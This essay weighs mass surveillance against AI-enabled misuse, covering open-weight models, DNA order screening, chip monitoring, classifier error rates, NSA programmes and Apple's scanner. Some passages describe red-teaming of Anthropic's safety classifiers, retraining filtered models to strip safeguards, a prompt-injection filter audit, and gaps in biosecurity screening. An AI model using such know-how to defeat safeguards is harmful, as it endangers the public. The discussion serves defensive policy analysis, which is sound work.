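A head start is useful, but finding a flaw protects no one until users install the fix. Epoch researchers reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The head of Hugging Face, the main website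 for sharing open models, replies that defenders also benefit from open models, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

A programmer can repair a software flaw in days, well within five months, but developing a vaccine or fitting buildings with better ventilation can take years. Staged release therefore helps least against biological attacks, the kind that best fits Bostrom's argument.

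### Do open models add much?

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained them further to make them as dangerous as they could. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues found that the retrained model did worse than OpenAI's hosted o3 on biology and hacking, and added at most a little to what other open models could already do in biology (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

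The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) makes a similar case about cyber attacks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* A few weeks earlier, he had written that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, and that openly releasing a model like Mythos would have been "an acceleration" more than "a step change in risk". After a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October, he largely stood by this but wrote that he was nervous and that "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming. Britain's cyber agency found more AI-assisted attacks, some of them using open models, but no new kind of attack, which offers some support for both his claim and his nervousness.

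The weakness of this reasoning is that small additions accumulate. Moonshot published three models between November 2025 and April 2026 that scored 146, 148 and 152 on Epoch's index. A reviewer who compared each with its predecessor would have found a modest improvement every time, but the third scored six points higher than the first, which is three-quarters of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It would be better to compare each model with what an attacker could do if no open model of that quality existed, but researchers have much less evidence about that.

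### The case for open weights

Open weights also protect people from surveillance. When someone runs a model on their own computer, no company has a record of their prompts to leak or give to the police. They can ask about an illness, an abortion or a plan to leave a violent husband as privately as they could read a book at home.

The other benefit is independence. AISI notes that a provider can't change or withdraw a model that runs on somebody else's computer. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone without a signal. No company had to approve either project. If a few companies ran all capable models, those companies, or a government that controlled them, could decide what everyone may ask. This is one form of the concentration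 of power that Amodei fears more than misuse by individuals.

Open weights can also help a repressive state. A secret police force that runs its own model to search citizens' messages doesn't have to worry that a foreign provider will close its account. The models also reflect their developers' choices, and the House report warns that those developers increasingly answer to Beijing.

Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one. How much a ban would restrict liberty depends on what it covered. Most of the benefits Krikorian describes come from models that are small or well behind the best, so a rule that held back only models with a demonstrated ability to help make mass-casualty weapons would preserve most of those benefits. It would still let some authority decide which models the public may own, and that authority might be tempted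 to widen the rule.

### What would it take to watch a local model?

A state that wanted to monitor private use of local models would need software on each machine that reads prompts and reports suspicious ones. Since owners control their machines, the state would also have to stop them from removing the software, perhaps by restricting which operating systems they may install. It would have to cover the computers people already own, and the software would have to recognise models that people had renamed and retrained.

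Monitoring only large servers would be easier and would cover the biggest models. But if Epoch's 2025 finding still holds, home computers would have similar abilities within about a year. Download sites could keep records of their users, but people can copy the files from one another. A list of everyone who had downloaded Qwen would also be almost all programmers, students and businesses.

Monitoring personal computers would be much more intrusive than monitoring by providers. OpenAI sees what users send it, and users can stop using the service. A monitor on a personal computer would run on the same machine that stores the owner's letters, photographs and medical records, and nobody could opt out. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment would probably apply because the government would be ordering the search.

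A ban on possessing certain weights would create the same problem, because the police can't find a file on a private disk without searching the disk. Controls before release affect only a few dozen developers. People who fear surveillance therefore have a reason to accept narrow limits on what developers publish, if they believe a dangerous open model would lead governments to demand monitoring of everyone.

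Such limits would need China's cooperation. Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but Beijing has since signalled that it will govern open models in tiers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of advanced models did not yet cover open ones.

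## Can watching chips, cloud computing and DNA orders replace watching people?

Someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no record with an AI company, but they still have to buy materials to grow a virus, and sellers can check their customers. Bostrom also suggested background checks for staff in some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists, though he expected targeted measures of this kind to give only partial protection. Such rules could replace mass surveillance only if the dangerous routes run through a few places.

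### How a DNA company screens an order

Made-to-order DNA is the best candidate for monitoring in place of people. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (Institute for Progress, 2026), written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, reports that they and their partners compared more than 200 possible points of intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and rated DNA highest. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it, and a DNA order, unlike an order for pipettes, shows what the customer wants to make. Only about 200 companies make DNA long enough to hold a whole gene, and about 70 per cent of them are in the United States, China or the European Union. Sentinel Bio funds screening tools and so has a stake in this conclusion, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) also describes synthesis as the key chokepoint.

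A DNA synthesis company that screens its orders checks each customer's identity and uses software to compare the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most orders match nothing, and the company ships them. When an order matches, an employee has to establish whether the customer has a good reason to want it, for example by looking up their institution, publications and any sanctions. Recent official guidance and industry standards agree on this arrangement, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. If the employee is not satisfied, the company should refuse the order and, where appropriate, report it. The government is then responsible for finding out whether a malicious person placed the order, as *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains.

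A company that screens DNA orders monitors all its customers, whether or not it suspects them, as OpenAI does. But its customers are mostly laboratories and businesses, and a DNA sequence reveals far less about a person's life than a year of conversations with a chatbot.

Human review is the expensive part of screening customers who order DNA. IFP cites a study in which a reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while AI assistance cut this to $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so checking a new customer by hand can cost up to about a fifth of the order's price.

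### How well does screening work now?

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, screen DNA orders voluntarily. They hold about 80 per cent of the world market, according to an undated estimate in *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. But an attacker could choose a supplier that does not screen, however small its sales. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a member of the industry calls the consortium's protocol useful but "largely an honor system".

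In May 2024 the researchers Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported a test of DNA order screening in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply disguised DNA from which a laboratory could have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of those companies belonged to the consortium, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The consortium replied that the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and that its members had screened them correctly.

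The reply has some merit, because a company should trust a famous laboratory more than a stranger, so the test is poor evidence of how companies would treat a stranger. But Sentinel Bio's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions. They add that several unpublished tests involving industry and government also found screening inadequate. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

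They also argue that screening can work without covering every company. They compare it to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that led police to stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. Similarly, a plotter who doesn't know which DNA companies screen risks an investigation with every order. But in the model they built with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande, screening by a few companies achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly once more than 50 or 60 per cent take part. Their goal for 2030 is that over 80 per cent of companies screen and that 90 per cent recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests.

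Screening DNA orders would still depend on deterrence and the police, as a rough calculation shows. If a plotter picked a company at random, the chance that it would stop the order would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so 28 per cent of plotters would get the DNA at the first attempt. If the rest could try other companies, nearly all would eventually get it. The share would stay at 28 per cent only if the police arrested every plotter after one refusal. Cutting the share from 100 to 28 per cent is a little over half a tenfold step on Bostrom's logarithmic scale, which removes about 18 per cent of the risk if the uncertainty spans three steps. Deterrence would reduce the risk further, by an amount nobody has measured, and many of those who got the DNA would fail in the laboratory.

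### What the law requires in December 2026

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy, issued on 5 November 2026, that requires anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

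Private buyers are exempt from the policy, so a supplier that serves only them need not screen anyone. Research without federal funding accounts for about 25 per cent of American work on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who took part in the 2024 test, hopes the policy will lead companies to screen all their customers anyway. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but was unsure whether NIST would get the money for its new duties.

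Certification also works against the uncertainty that Sentinel Bio's staff want to create. Researchers who must buy from certified suppliers need to know which suppliers are certified, and a plotter could probably find out too.

Two bipartisan bills would fill the gap by covering privately funded buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. H.R. 10197 went to a House committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version. Compulsory screening has unusually broad support. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for it in June in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), whose signatories included OpenAI's head, Sam Altman.

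Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since October 2024. Its government has named compulsory screening a priority, and Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported in August that the government planned tighter control of AI in gene-making technology. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would require every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. They found no national screening policy in China, which has a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA. However, the large Chinese firm BGI belongs to the consortium.

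Export controls in more than 50 countries penalise companies that send dangerous sequences abroad without a licence, but none of the United States, Britain or the EU yet requires every DNA company to screen domestic orders. American rules may influence suppliers in other countries, because buyers in the United States make 30 to 40 per cent of world purchases. Sentinel Bio's staff met a German supplier that had adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. But a supplier could screen only the customers who need it to qualify.

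### Desktop machines and short fragments

Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees an order. The November policy requires a new machine to refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. According to 王方, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected that this does nothing about machines already in use, since the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Benchtop synthesizers are few now, but they are on course to become more common and to make longer sequences. Sentinel Bio's staff know of nobody who works full-time on securing them.

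Short fragments of DNA are harder to screen than whole genes because a harmless organism may share a short stretch with a dangerous one, so software that flagged every match would raise constant false alarms. Up to five times as many companies make short fragments as make gene-length DNA, and each sees only the orders a customer places with it. A shared clearing house could link a customer's orders across companies, and early work on one has begun. It would also hold a record of what many biologists buy, unless cryptography like SecureDNA's hid most of it.

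Gronvall's other objection is that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. Sentinel Bio's staff agree that controlling access to live pathogens is about as important as controlling DNA orders, because modifying a virus is far easier than building one. Governments would therefore have to secure laboratory collections as well as DNA companies.

### Watching chips and the cloud

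Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and few customers can afford enough of them to train a leading model.

The simplest measure is an identity check on people who rent chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyber attacks. President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, but the identity checks rested on a separate order from 2021. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use restricted American chips over the internet.

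Location checks are meant to expose smuggled chips. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,000 kilometres (10 × 200 ÷ 2, since the signal goes both ways). A chip sold to Singapore but installed in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up. Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export.

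Other proposals would build monitoring or limits into the chips themselves. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, suggested in 2023 that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check a developer's account of its work. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence, or to exchange data at full speed only within a small group. The second design would let a buyer run models but not combine thousands of chips to train a very large one.

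These measures suit the training of large models because it takes so much computation. The order that Trump revoked required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Reaching that threshold would take about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Putting a million tokens through a model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, or about one seven-billionth of the threshold. Retraining a model of that size on 300 million tokens, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did to attack their filtered models, takes about 10<sup>19</sup> operations, which is still millions of times below the threshold.

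A threshold low enough to catch such uses would also cover students, hospitals and small businesses. Cloud companies could check the identity of everyone who rents a single chip. But to learn what a customer asked the model, they would have to read the customer's data, which is the kind of monitoring that chokepoints are supposed to make unnecessary.

Records of chips and large training runs could help prevent misuse by showing a government which companies are able to publish a dangerous open-weight model, including companies that would prefer not to disclose this. The government would still need the power to stop publication, and the records would be of little help once the weights were public.

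### Comparing the chokepoints

| Chokepoint | What the monitor sees | Who is affected | Attacks it could prevent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA orders | Customer and sequence | Laboratories and biotechnology firms | Pathogens built from ordered DNA | Suppliers that don't screen, short fragments, trusted insiders |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Each job sent to the machine | Laboratories that own one | Pathogens built from DNA made in-house | Older machines without controls |
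| Cloud customers | Name and amount of computing | Everyone who rents servers, or only large or foreign customers | Misuse that needs a large model trained on rented chips | False identities, small jobs, cloud companies abroad |
| Chip location | Rough position of each chip | Buyers of advanced exported chips | Misuse by foreign groups or states that need smuggled chips | Chips sold without the feature, misuse within permitted countries |
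| Limits built into chips | Size of a training run, perhaps samples of the model | Operators of large data centres | Misuse that needs a secretly trained large model | Published models, more efficient training |
| Bostrom's freedom tag | Almost everything a person does | Everyone | Any attack with visible preparations | Missed signs, false alarms, abuse by the authorities |

### Which threats have no chokepoint?

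Computer attacks have no real chokepoint to monitor, because the attacker needs only an ordinary computer, an internet connection and a model that anyone can download. Governments can push software companies to repair flaws faster without watching anybody. As long as these attacks stay far below Bostrom's threshold, they are a weak reason to monitor whole populations.

Customer checks also miss insiders, who have a legitimate reason to handle dangerous material. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them. Background checks and closer supervision in such laboratories address this danger directly, and they apply to people who have chosen sensitive work.

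For engineered pathogens, the catastrophic threat that AI seems most likely to worsen, controls at chokepoints such as DNA orders considerably weaken the case for monitoring the general public. Dangerous orders can still get through today, but much of the problem comes from gaps in the law that governments know how to close. Closing them is also cheap. A British analysis cited by IFP estimated that compulsory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. A government that still lets DNA companies skip screening has a weak case for demanding access to everyone's chats to prevent a pandemic.

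Bostrom's argument would regain much of its force if benchtop machines that could print a whole viral genome became common before manufacturers built screening into them. Synthetic DNA would then be much more like the glass and metal of his thought experiment. Sentinel Bio's staff say adding controls now is far easier than refitting thousands of machines later.

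## Can monitoring pick out a few plotters among a billion users?

When a threat has no chokepoint, the alternative is to search a large population for the few people who mean harm. How well this works depends on the base rate, or how common such people are in that population. If they are very rare, even an accurate search will flag mostly innocent people.

### A worked example

Suppose a billion people use an AI service and 100 of them are planning a mass killing. That is one in ten million, which lies between Bostrom's figure of one in a million and the rough figure of one in 30 million drawn from Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. The provider scans everyone's conversations with a classifier, which flags 99 per cent of the plotters and, by mistake, 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

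- Plotters flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Innocent people flagged: 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flagged person in 10,000 is a plotter. A classifier that caught all 100 plotters instead of 99 would add one true alarm and leave the million false ones. Improving the ratio therefore requires a lower false-positive rate, the share of innocent people flagged. Bostrom thought the public might accept a ratio of 100 innocent people per plotter. With 99 plotters flagged, that would allow 9,900 innocent people to be flagged out of a billion, a false-positive rate of about 0.001 per cent.

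Bayes' theorem gives the same result in terms of odds. The odds that a given user is a plotter start at 1 to 10 million. A flag is 990 times as common among plotters as among other people (99% ÷ 0.1%), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 10,000. To reach 1 to 100, the flag would have to be 100,000 times as common among plotters. If Bostrom's one in a million were right, there would be 1,000 plotters, and a flag 10,000 times as common among them would be enough.

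### How accurate are real classifiers?

Anthropic has published figures for the classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a month-long trial on real traffic, from December 2025, in which the software flagged 0.05 per cent of queries, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier system. Both figures count every flag, including those Anthropic would consider justified, such as a flag on a curious teenager's question about how to make nerve gas. In a search for plotters that flag would be a false alarm, so 0.05 per cent is close to the false-positive rate.

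The classifier's flag rate of 0.05% is 50 times too high for Bostrom's ratio, and it is a rate per query, whereas the worked example counts people. If each of a billion users sent one query a day, the classifier would flag 500,000 queries a day. If the flags fell at random, about one user in six would be flagged at least once within a year (1 − 0.9995<sup>365</sup> ≈ 0.17).

Working chemists would set off far more false alarms than other people, and some would be under almost permanent suspicion. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of an easier set of chemistry questions and 26 per cent of a harder set.

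Anthropic can tolerate such errors because its classifiers only block an answer, which a chemist can look up elsewhere. The same error rate would be unacceptable if each flag led to a police visit.

Nobody knows how many real plotters a classifier would catch, because nobody has a collection of real plotters to test it on, so the 99 per cent in the example is an assumption. The nearest substitute is to pay experts to attack the system. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that this took 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. No attacker found a single method that got all eight target questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence that the classifiers block dangerous answers, but not that they would notice a murderer who asked only innocent-looking questions.

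### A second and a third look

A sensible monitoring system would not act on the first flag. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the company's two-stage system. A probe that uses little compute screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, and passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier. The probe flags about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, according to United Nations University, and the combined system refuses 0.05 per cent.

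Adding stages to the worked example greatly changes the result if each later stage keeps 95 per cent of the plotters and 1 per cent of the innocent people who reach it.

| Stage | Plotters left | Innocent people left | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 10 million |
| First classifier | 99 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Second review | 94 | 10,000 | 106 |
| Third review | 89 | 100 | 1 |

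The second review nearly reaches Bostrom's ratio and the third goes far beyond it. The base rate therefore doesn't prove that mass monitoring can't work, although critics sometimes present it as proof. It does mean that success depends on the later stages, which have drawbacks of their own.

If people carried out the second review, strangers would read the private conversations of a million innocent users. At ten minutes per user, this would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 90 full-time staff for a year. A large company could easily afford that, so any limit on the reading would have to come from rules. If software did the second review, people would read only the 10,000 cases that remained.

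Published error rates may not show how much of the monitored traffic people read. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a filter meant to catch instructions hidden in the material an AI system works with. In one set-up, 68.5 per cent of all the test traffic went to a human reviewer, and none of the usual accuracy figures reflected this. Depending on how the results were counted, the same run either had a false-positive rate of 11.7 per cent and caught 95 per cent of attacks, or had a false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent and caught fewer than 1 per cent. The test set contained thousands of attacks, so a smaller share of ordinary traffic would probably go to reviewers. A company that advertises a low error rate for its monitoring should also have to say how many conversations its staff read.

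The table also assumes that each review's mistakes are independent of those made in earlier reviews. Suppose instead that 20,000 of the million false alarms are researchers whose work looks dangerous to any software. The second classifier would pass along all of them and 1 per cent of the others, leaving nearly 30,000 innocent people instead of 10,000. Clearing the researchers would require information from outside the chats, such as their employer, publications or purchases. DNA companies already check customers this way. So making the later stages accurate largely means collecting more information about innocent people.

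Each stage of review loses some plotters. The first classifier missed one in 100, and after three stages the system has missed 11 in 100. If the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is uncertain across three tenfold steps, as in one version of Bostrom's reasoning, the first classifier alone would remove two-thirds of the risk, and all three stages together would remove about a third.

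### Has bulk collection stopped attacks?

Surveillance against terrorism is the closest thing to a test. After the Snowden disclosures, American intelligence agencies listed 54 cases in which they said the bulk telephone programme or Section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, had "contributed to a success story".

Medine's board, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), examined the 12 cases that involved telephone records. It found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States, or directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years the programme had arguably identified one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. Moalin was not planning an attack,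 and the FBI had investigated him before.

In most of the 12 cases, the records added details about people investigators already suspected, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. The FBI usually had the same details from other sources. The board recommended ending the programme.

Surveillance under Section 702 did much better. PCLOB reported in July 2014 that information collected under it provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 cases and supported existing investigations in about 20. These cases led to well over a hundred arrests. In September 2009, for example, the NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to him with an urgent question about mixing explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who was about to bomb the New York subway.

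Under Section 702, however, the NSA must choose each target rather than search the whole population, so PCLOB declined to call the programme bulk collection. The NSA chose 89,138 targets in 2013, and PCLOB noted that it needs much less evidence to pick one than a court would require for an ordinary wiretap. In the vast majority of the successful cases, the NSA began with a specific person it had reason to link to terrorism. It found Zazi, for example, by watching a known courier. But a lone attacker who learns from a chatbot may never write to anyone on a watch list.

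An independent count supports the same conclusion. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014) used public records to work out how the investigation of each of 225 people began. All had been charged with or killed over jihadist terrorism since 2001, and nearly all were Americans or US residents.

| What started the investigation | People | Share |
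|---|---|---|
| Tip from family or community | 40 | 17.8% |
| Informant | 36 | 16.0% |
| Report of suspicious activity from someone else | 19 | 8.4% |
| Other intelligence, from the CIA, FBI and others | 18 | 8.0% |
| Routine police work | 12 | 5.3% |
| Section 702 | 10 | 4.4% |
| The suspect's own publicity | 9 | 4.0% |
| Bulk telephone records | 4 | 1.8% |
| NSA surveillance of unknown type | 3 | 1.3% |
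| Nobody stopped the plot before violence | 12 | 5.3% |
| Unclear | 62 | 27.6% |

The four people in the telephone row are Moalin and his three co-defendants.

In *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes (2014) called the study fatally flawed. He objected that the NSA spies on foreigners, so a list of Americans is the wrong place to look for its successes, and that its best work abroad might never reach an American court. He added that some of the cases predated the programmes, and that information can also matter after an investigation has begun. After the Boston Marathon bombing, for example, telephone records could have shown whether the bombers had accomplices abroad.

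The first two objections are strong, and PCLOB's figures support them, since about 40 of the cases it reviewed took place entirely overseas. The point about later stages is a sound defence of the NSA, but it doesn't help the argument for watching everyone, which depends on surveillance finding people nobody suspects. We can measure that by how often surveillance supplied the first lead in a case.

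More recent official examples also tend to concern known suspects. *FISA Section 702 Vignettes* (2024), published by the US government, describes a man who had picked out infrastructure sites to attack in 2023. The FBI had already identified him when it searched the Section 702 data, and it searched repeatedly to follow him as he changed messaging services. FBI searches for Americans in these data fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024 and then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). In April 2026, when PCLOB had only one member, its staff warned that searching too little "could lead to a failure to identify threats". That worry is reasonable, but the staff did not cite a missed threat in that passage.

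None of this tests software that reads everyone's conversations. AI companies do use such software, and they have already found people nobody suspected, including the Tumbler Ridge attacker. OpenAI made 200 referrals in one quarter, but it is impossible to tell how many were correct without knowing what the police found.

### Reasons to expect better results

Classifiers are improving quickly. Anthropic's flag rate fell more than sevenfold between the two systems, and *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on the chemistry questions, which suggests that much of the problem was the classifiers' limited ability. In a 2018 talk on the future of surveillance, Ben Garfinkel pointed out that people can measure software's false-positive rate and argue about whether it is too high, which is hardly possible with a police officer's hunches.

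Another fiftyfold improvement is conceivable, but a better monitor can only use what people type, and a careful poisoner will try to type what a student would. Anyone with enough traffic can measure false alarms, but missed plotters stay hidden until they attack.

Mass killers might be easier to detect than ordinary criminals. A biological attack would take months of reading, buying and practising, and each step is a chance to notice something. If monitoring had a 30 per cent chance of catching a plotter in any month, the chance over six months would be 88 per cent (1 − 0.7<sup>6</sup>). But false alarms also accumulate over six months, so the extra time helps only if a plotter's behaviour is really unusual.

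Combining sources is more powerful. Garfinkel gives the example of a robber who hits several banks. Thousands of phones may have been near any one of them, but very few near all of them. If one innocent person in a thousand had suspicious chats, one in a thousand made suspicious purchases, and the two were unrelated, only 1,000 innocent people in a billion would have done both. But the two are related, because biologists do both, so the real number would be higher. The method also requires someone to link everyone's chats to their purchases, which is much closer to the freedom tag than to a company checking its own service.

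The terrorism cases give this reply mixed support. Family, neighbours and strangers started about a quarter of the investigations, so plotters do let things slip, but mostly to people around them. Only 4 per cent gave themselves away by publicising their extremism.

A system can also prevent attacks it never detects, by making people think they would fail. The people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual don't fear punishment, but even those willing to die may be put off by the prospect of failure. Zazi drove to New York planning to attack within the week, but went home once he realised that the police were following him. The thought that software might be reading one's chats is a much weaker deterrent than being followed closely by police. Nobody can count the plots that people abandoned for this reason. Deterrence also depends on publicising the monitoring, which lets careful plotters know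 which services to avoid.

### Plotters who use something else

The classifier cannot flag a plotter who runs a downloaded model at home. If half of the 100 plotters did so, it would flag about 50 instead of 99, and there would still be a million false alarms. Even if every later review were perfect, the number of attackers would fall by only about half, which on Bostrom's reasoning would remove 5 to 10 per cent of the risk.

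## What does the fight over scanning private messages show about narrow monitoring?

To monitor someone who runs a downloaded model, a state would need software on that person's own machine. Governments and technology companies have already fought over such software, known as client-side scanning, as a way to find images of child sexual abuse before encryption hides them. Its supporters wanted it to run automatically, look only for those images and reveal nothing about people who had no such images. That fight is the most direct real test of whether mass surveillance can stay narrow.

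### How Apple's system would have worked

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced a scanner for photographs that an iPhone was about to upload to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. Other companies used their own servers to compare users' files with lists of illegal images. Apple wanted the phone to do the comparison, so that the company would learn nothing about most people's pictures.

1. The phone computes a perceptual hash of each picture, a short string of digits that stays the same if someone shrinks or recompresses the picture. Apple called its version NeuralHash.
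2. The phone compares the hash with a list of hashes of known abuse images. At least two child-protection organisations under different governments supply the hashes, and Apple keeps only those that appear on both lists. Apple encrypts the list before putting it on phones, so the owner can't read it, and the phone itself can't tell whether a picture matched.
3. The phone uploads the picture with an encrypted "safety voucher" that contains the hash and a small copy of the picture. Each matching voucher gives Apple one piece of the key that unlocks the copies.
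4. Apple needs about 30 pieces to rebuild the key. The mathematics resembles drawing a straight line, which takes two points, because one point alone fits any number of lines. Apple's curve takes 30 points, and 29 reveal nothing. Phones also send some fake matches, so Apple can't count the real ones below the threshold.
5. Above the threshold, Apple checks the small copies with a second, private hash, and then an employee looks at them. If the employee confirms the matches, Apple closes the account and reports the user to the child-protection centre NCMEC.

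Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion per year. In its tests, three of 100 million innocent photographs matched the list. To be safe, it assumed a rate of one in a million when it chose the threshold.

The arithmetic is correct if errors are independent. Someone with five million photographs would expect five false matches, and the chance of 30 would be about 3 in 100 trillion. But people take many similar pictures of the same scene, so one false match makes others more likely. The calculation also leaves out matches that someone creates deliberately.

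### Collisions and withdrawal

Thirteen days after the announcement, a programmer published a copy of NeuralHash extracted from Apple's existing software. Within hours, Cory Cornelius, a researcher at Intel, made a speckled grey image with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow searched ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.4 million pictures, and found two pairs of unrelated images with identical hashes. Finding two among roughly a trillion possible pairs fits Apple's claim that accidental matches are rare.

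The deliberate collision was more worrying because it meant someone could make an innocent-looking picture that the scanner would treat as illegal. Apple replied that the published version was not the final one and that the second hash would catch such tricks. That is a reasonable defence against framing, since an attacker would have had to get about 30 such pictures into the victim's library and past a human reviewer. It doesn't help against evasion, because slight changes could stop a picture from matching, as Lukas Struppek and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt showed later in 2021. The system would therefore have worked best against offenders who took no precautions.

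Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, saying that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. On the day it abandoned the plan, it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. Apple's head of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, explained the decision further in an August 2023 letter to a child-safety group. He wrote that scanning everyone's private files would create new openings for data thieves, and that looking for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

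In August 2021 Apple promised to refuse any government that asked it to add other images to the list. By 2023 it was citing the risk of such demands as a reason against scanning, although the cryptography was no weaker than before.

### The researchers and the intelligence officials

Two papers make the opposing cases better than most of the later political debate. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (October 2021), Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and 12 other security researchers argued against client-side scanning in general. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (July 2022), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors in British intelligence writing in a personal capacity, argued that it could be safe in many situations.

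Abelson and colleagues mainly argued that scanning before encryption defeats the purpose of encryption, even though the cipher remains intact. A scanner could search things on people's phones that they have never sent to anyone, without a warrant or any suspicion. They compared this to bulk interception carried out on everybody's devices. Levy and Robinson answered that not scanning also harms people. Companies already scan unencrypted services, and if those services adopt encryption without a replacement for scanning, reports of abuse will fall. Britain's National Crime Agency estimated at the time that such reports contributed to about 800 arrests a month.

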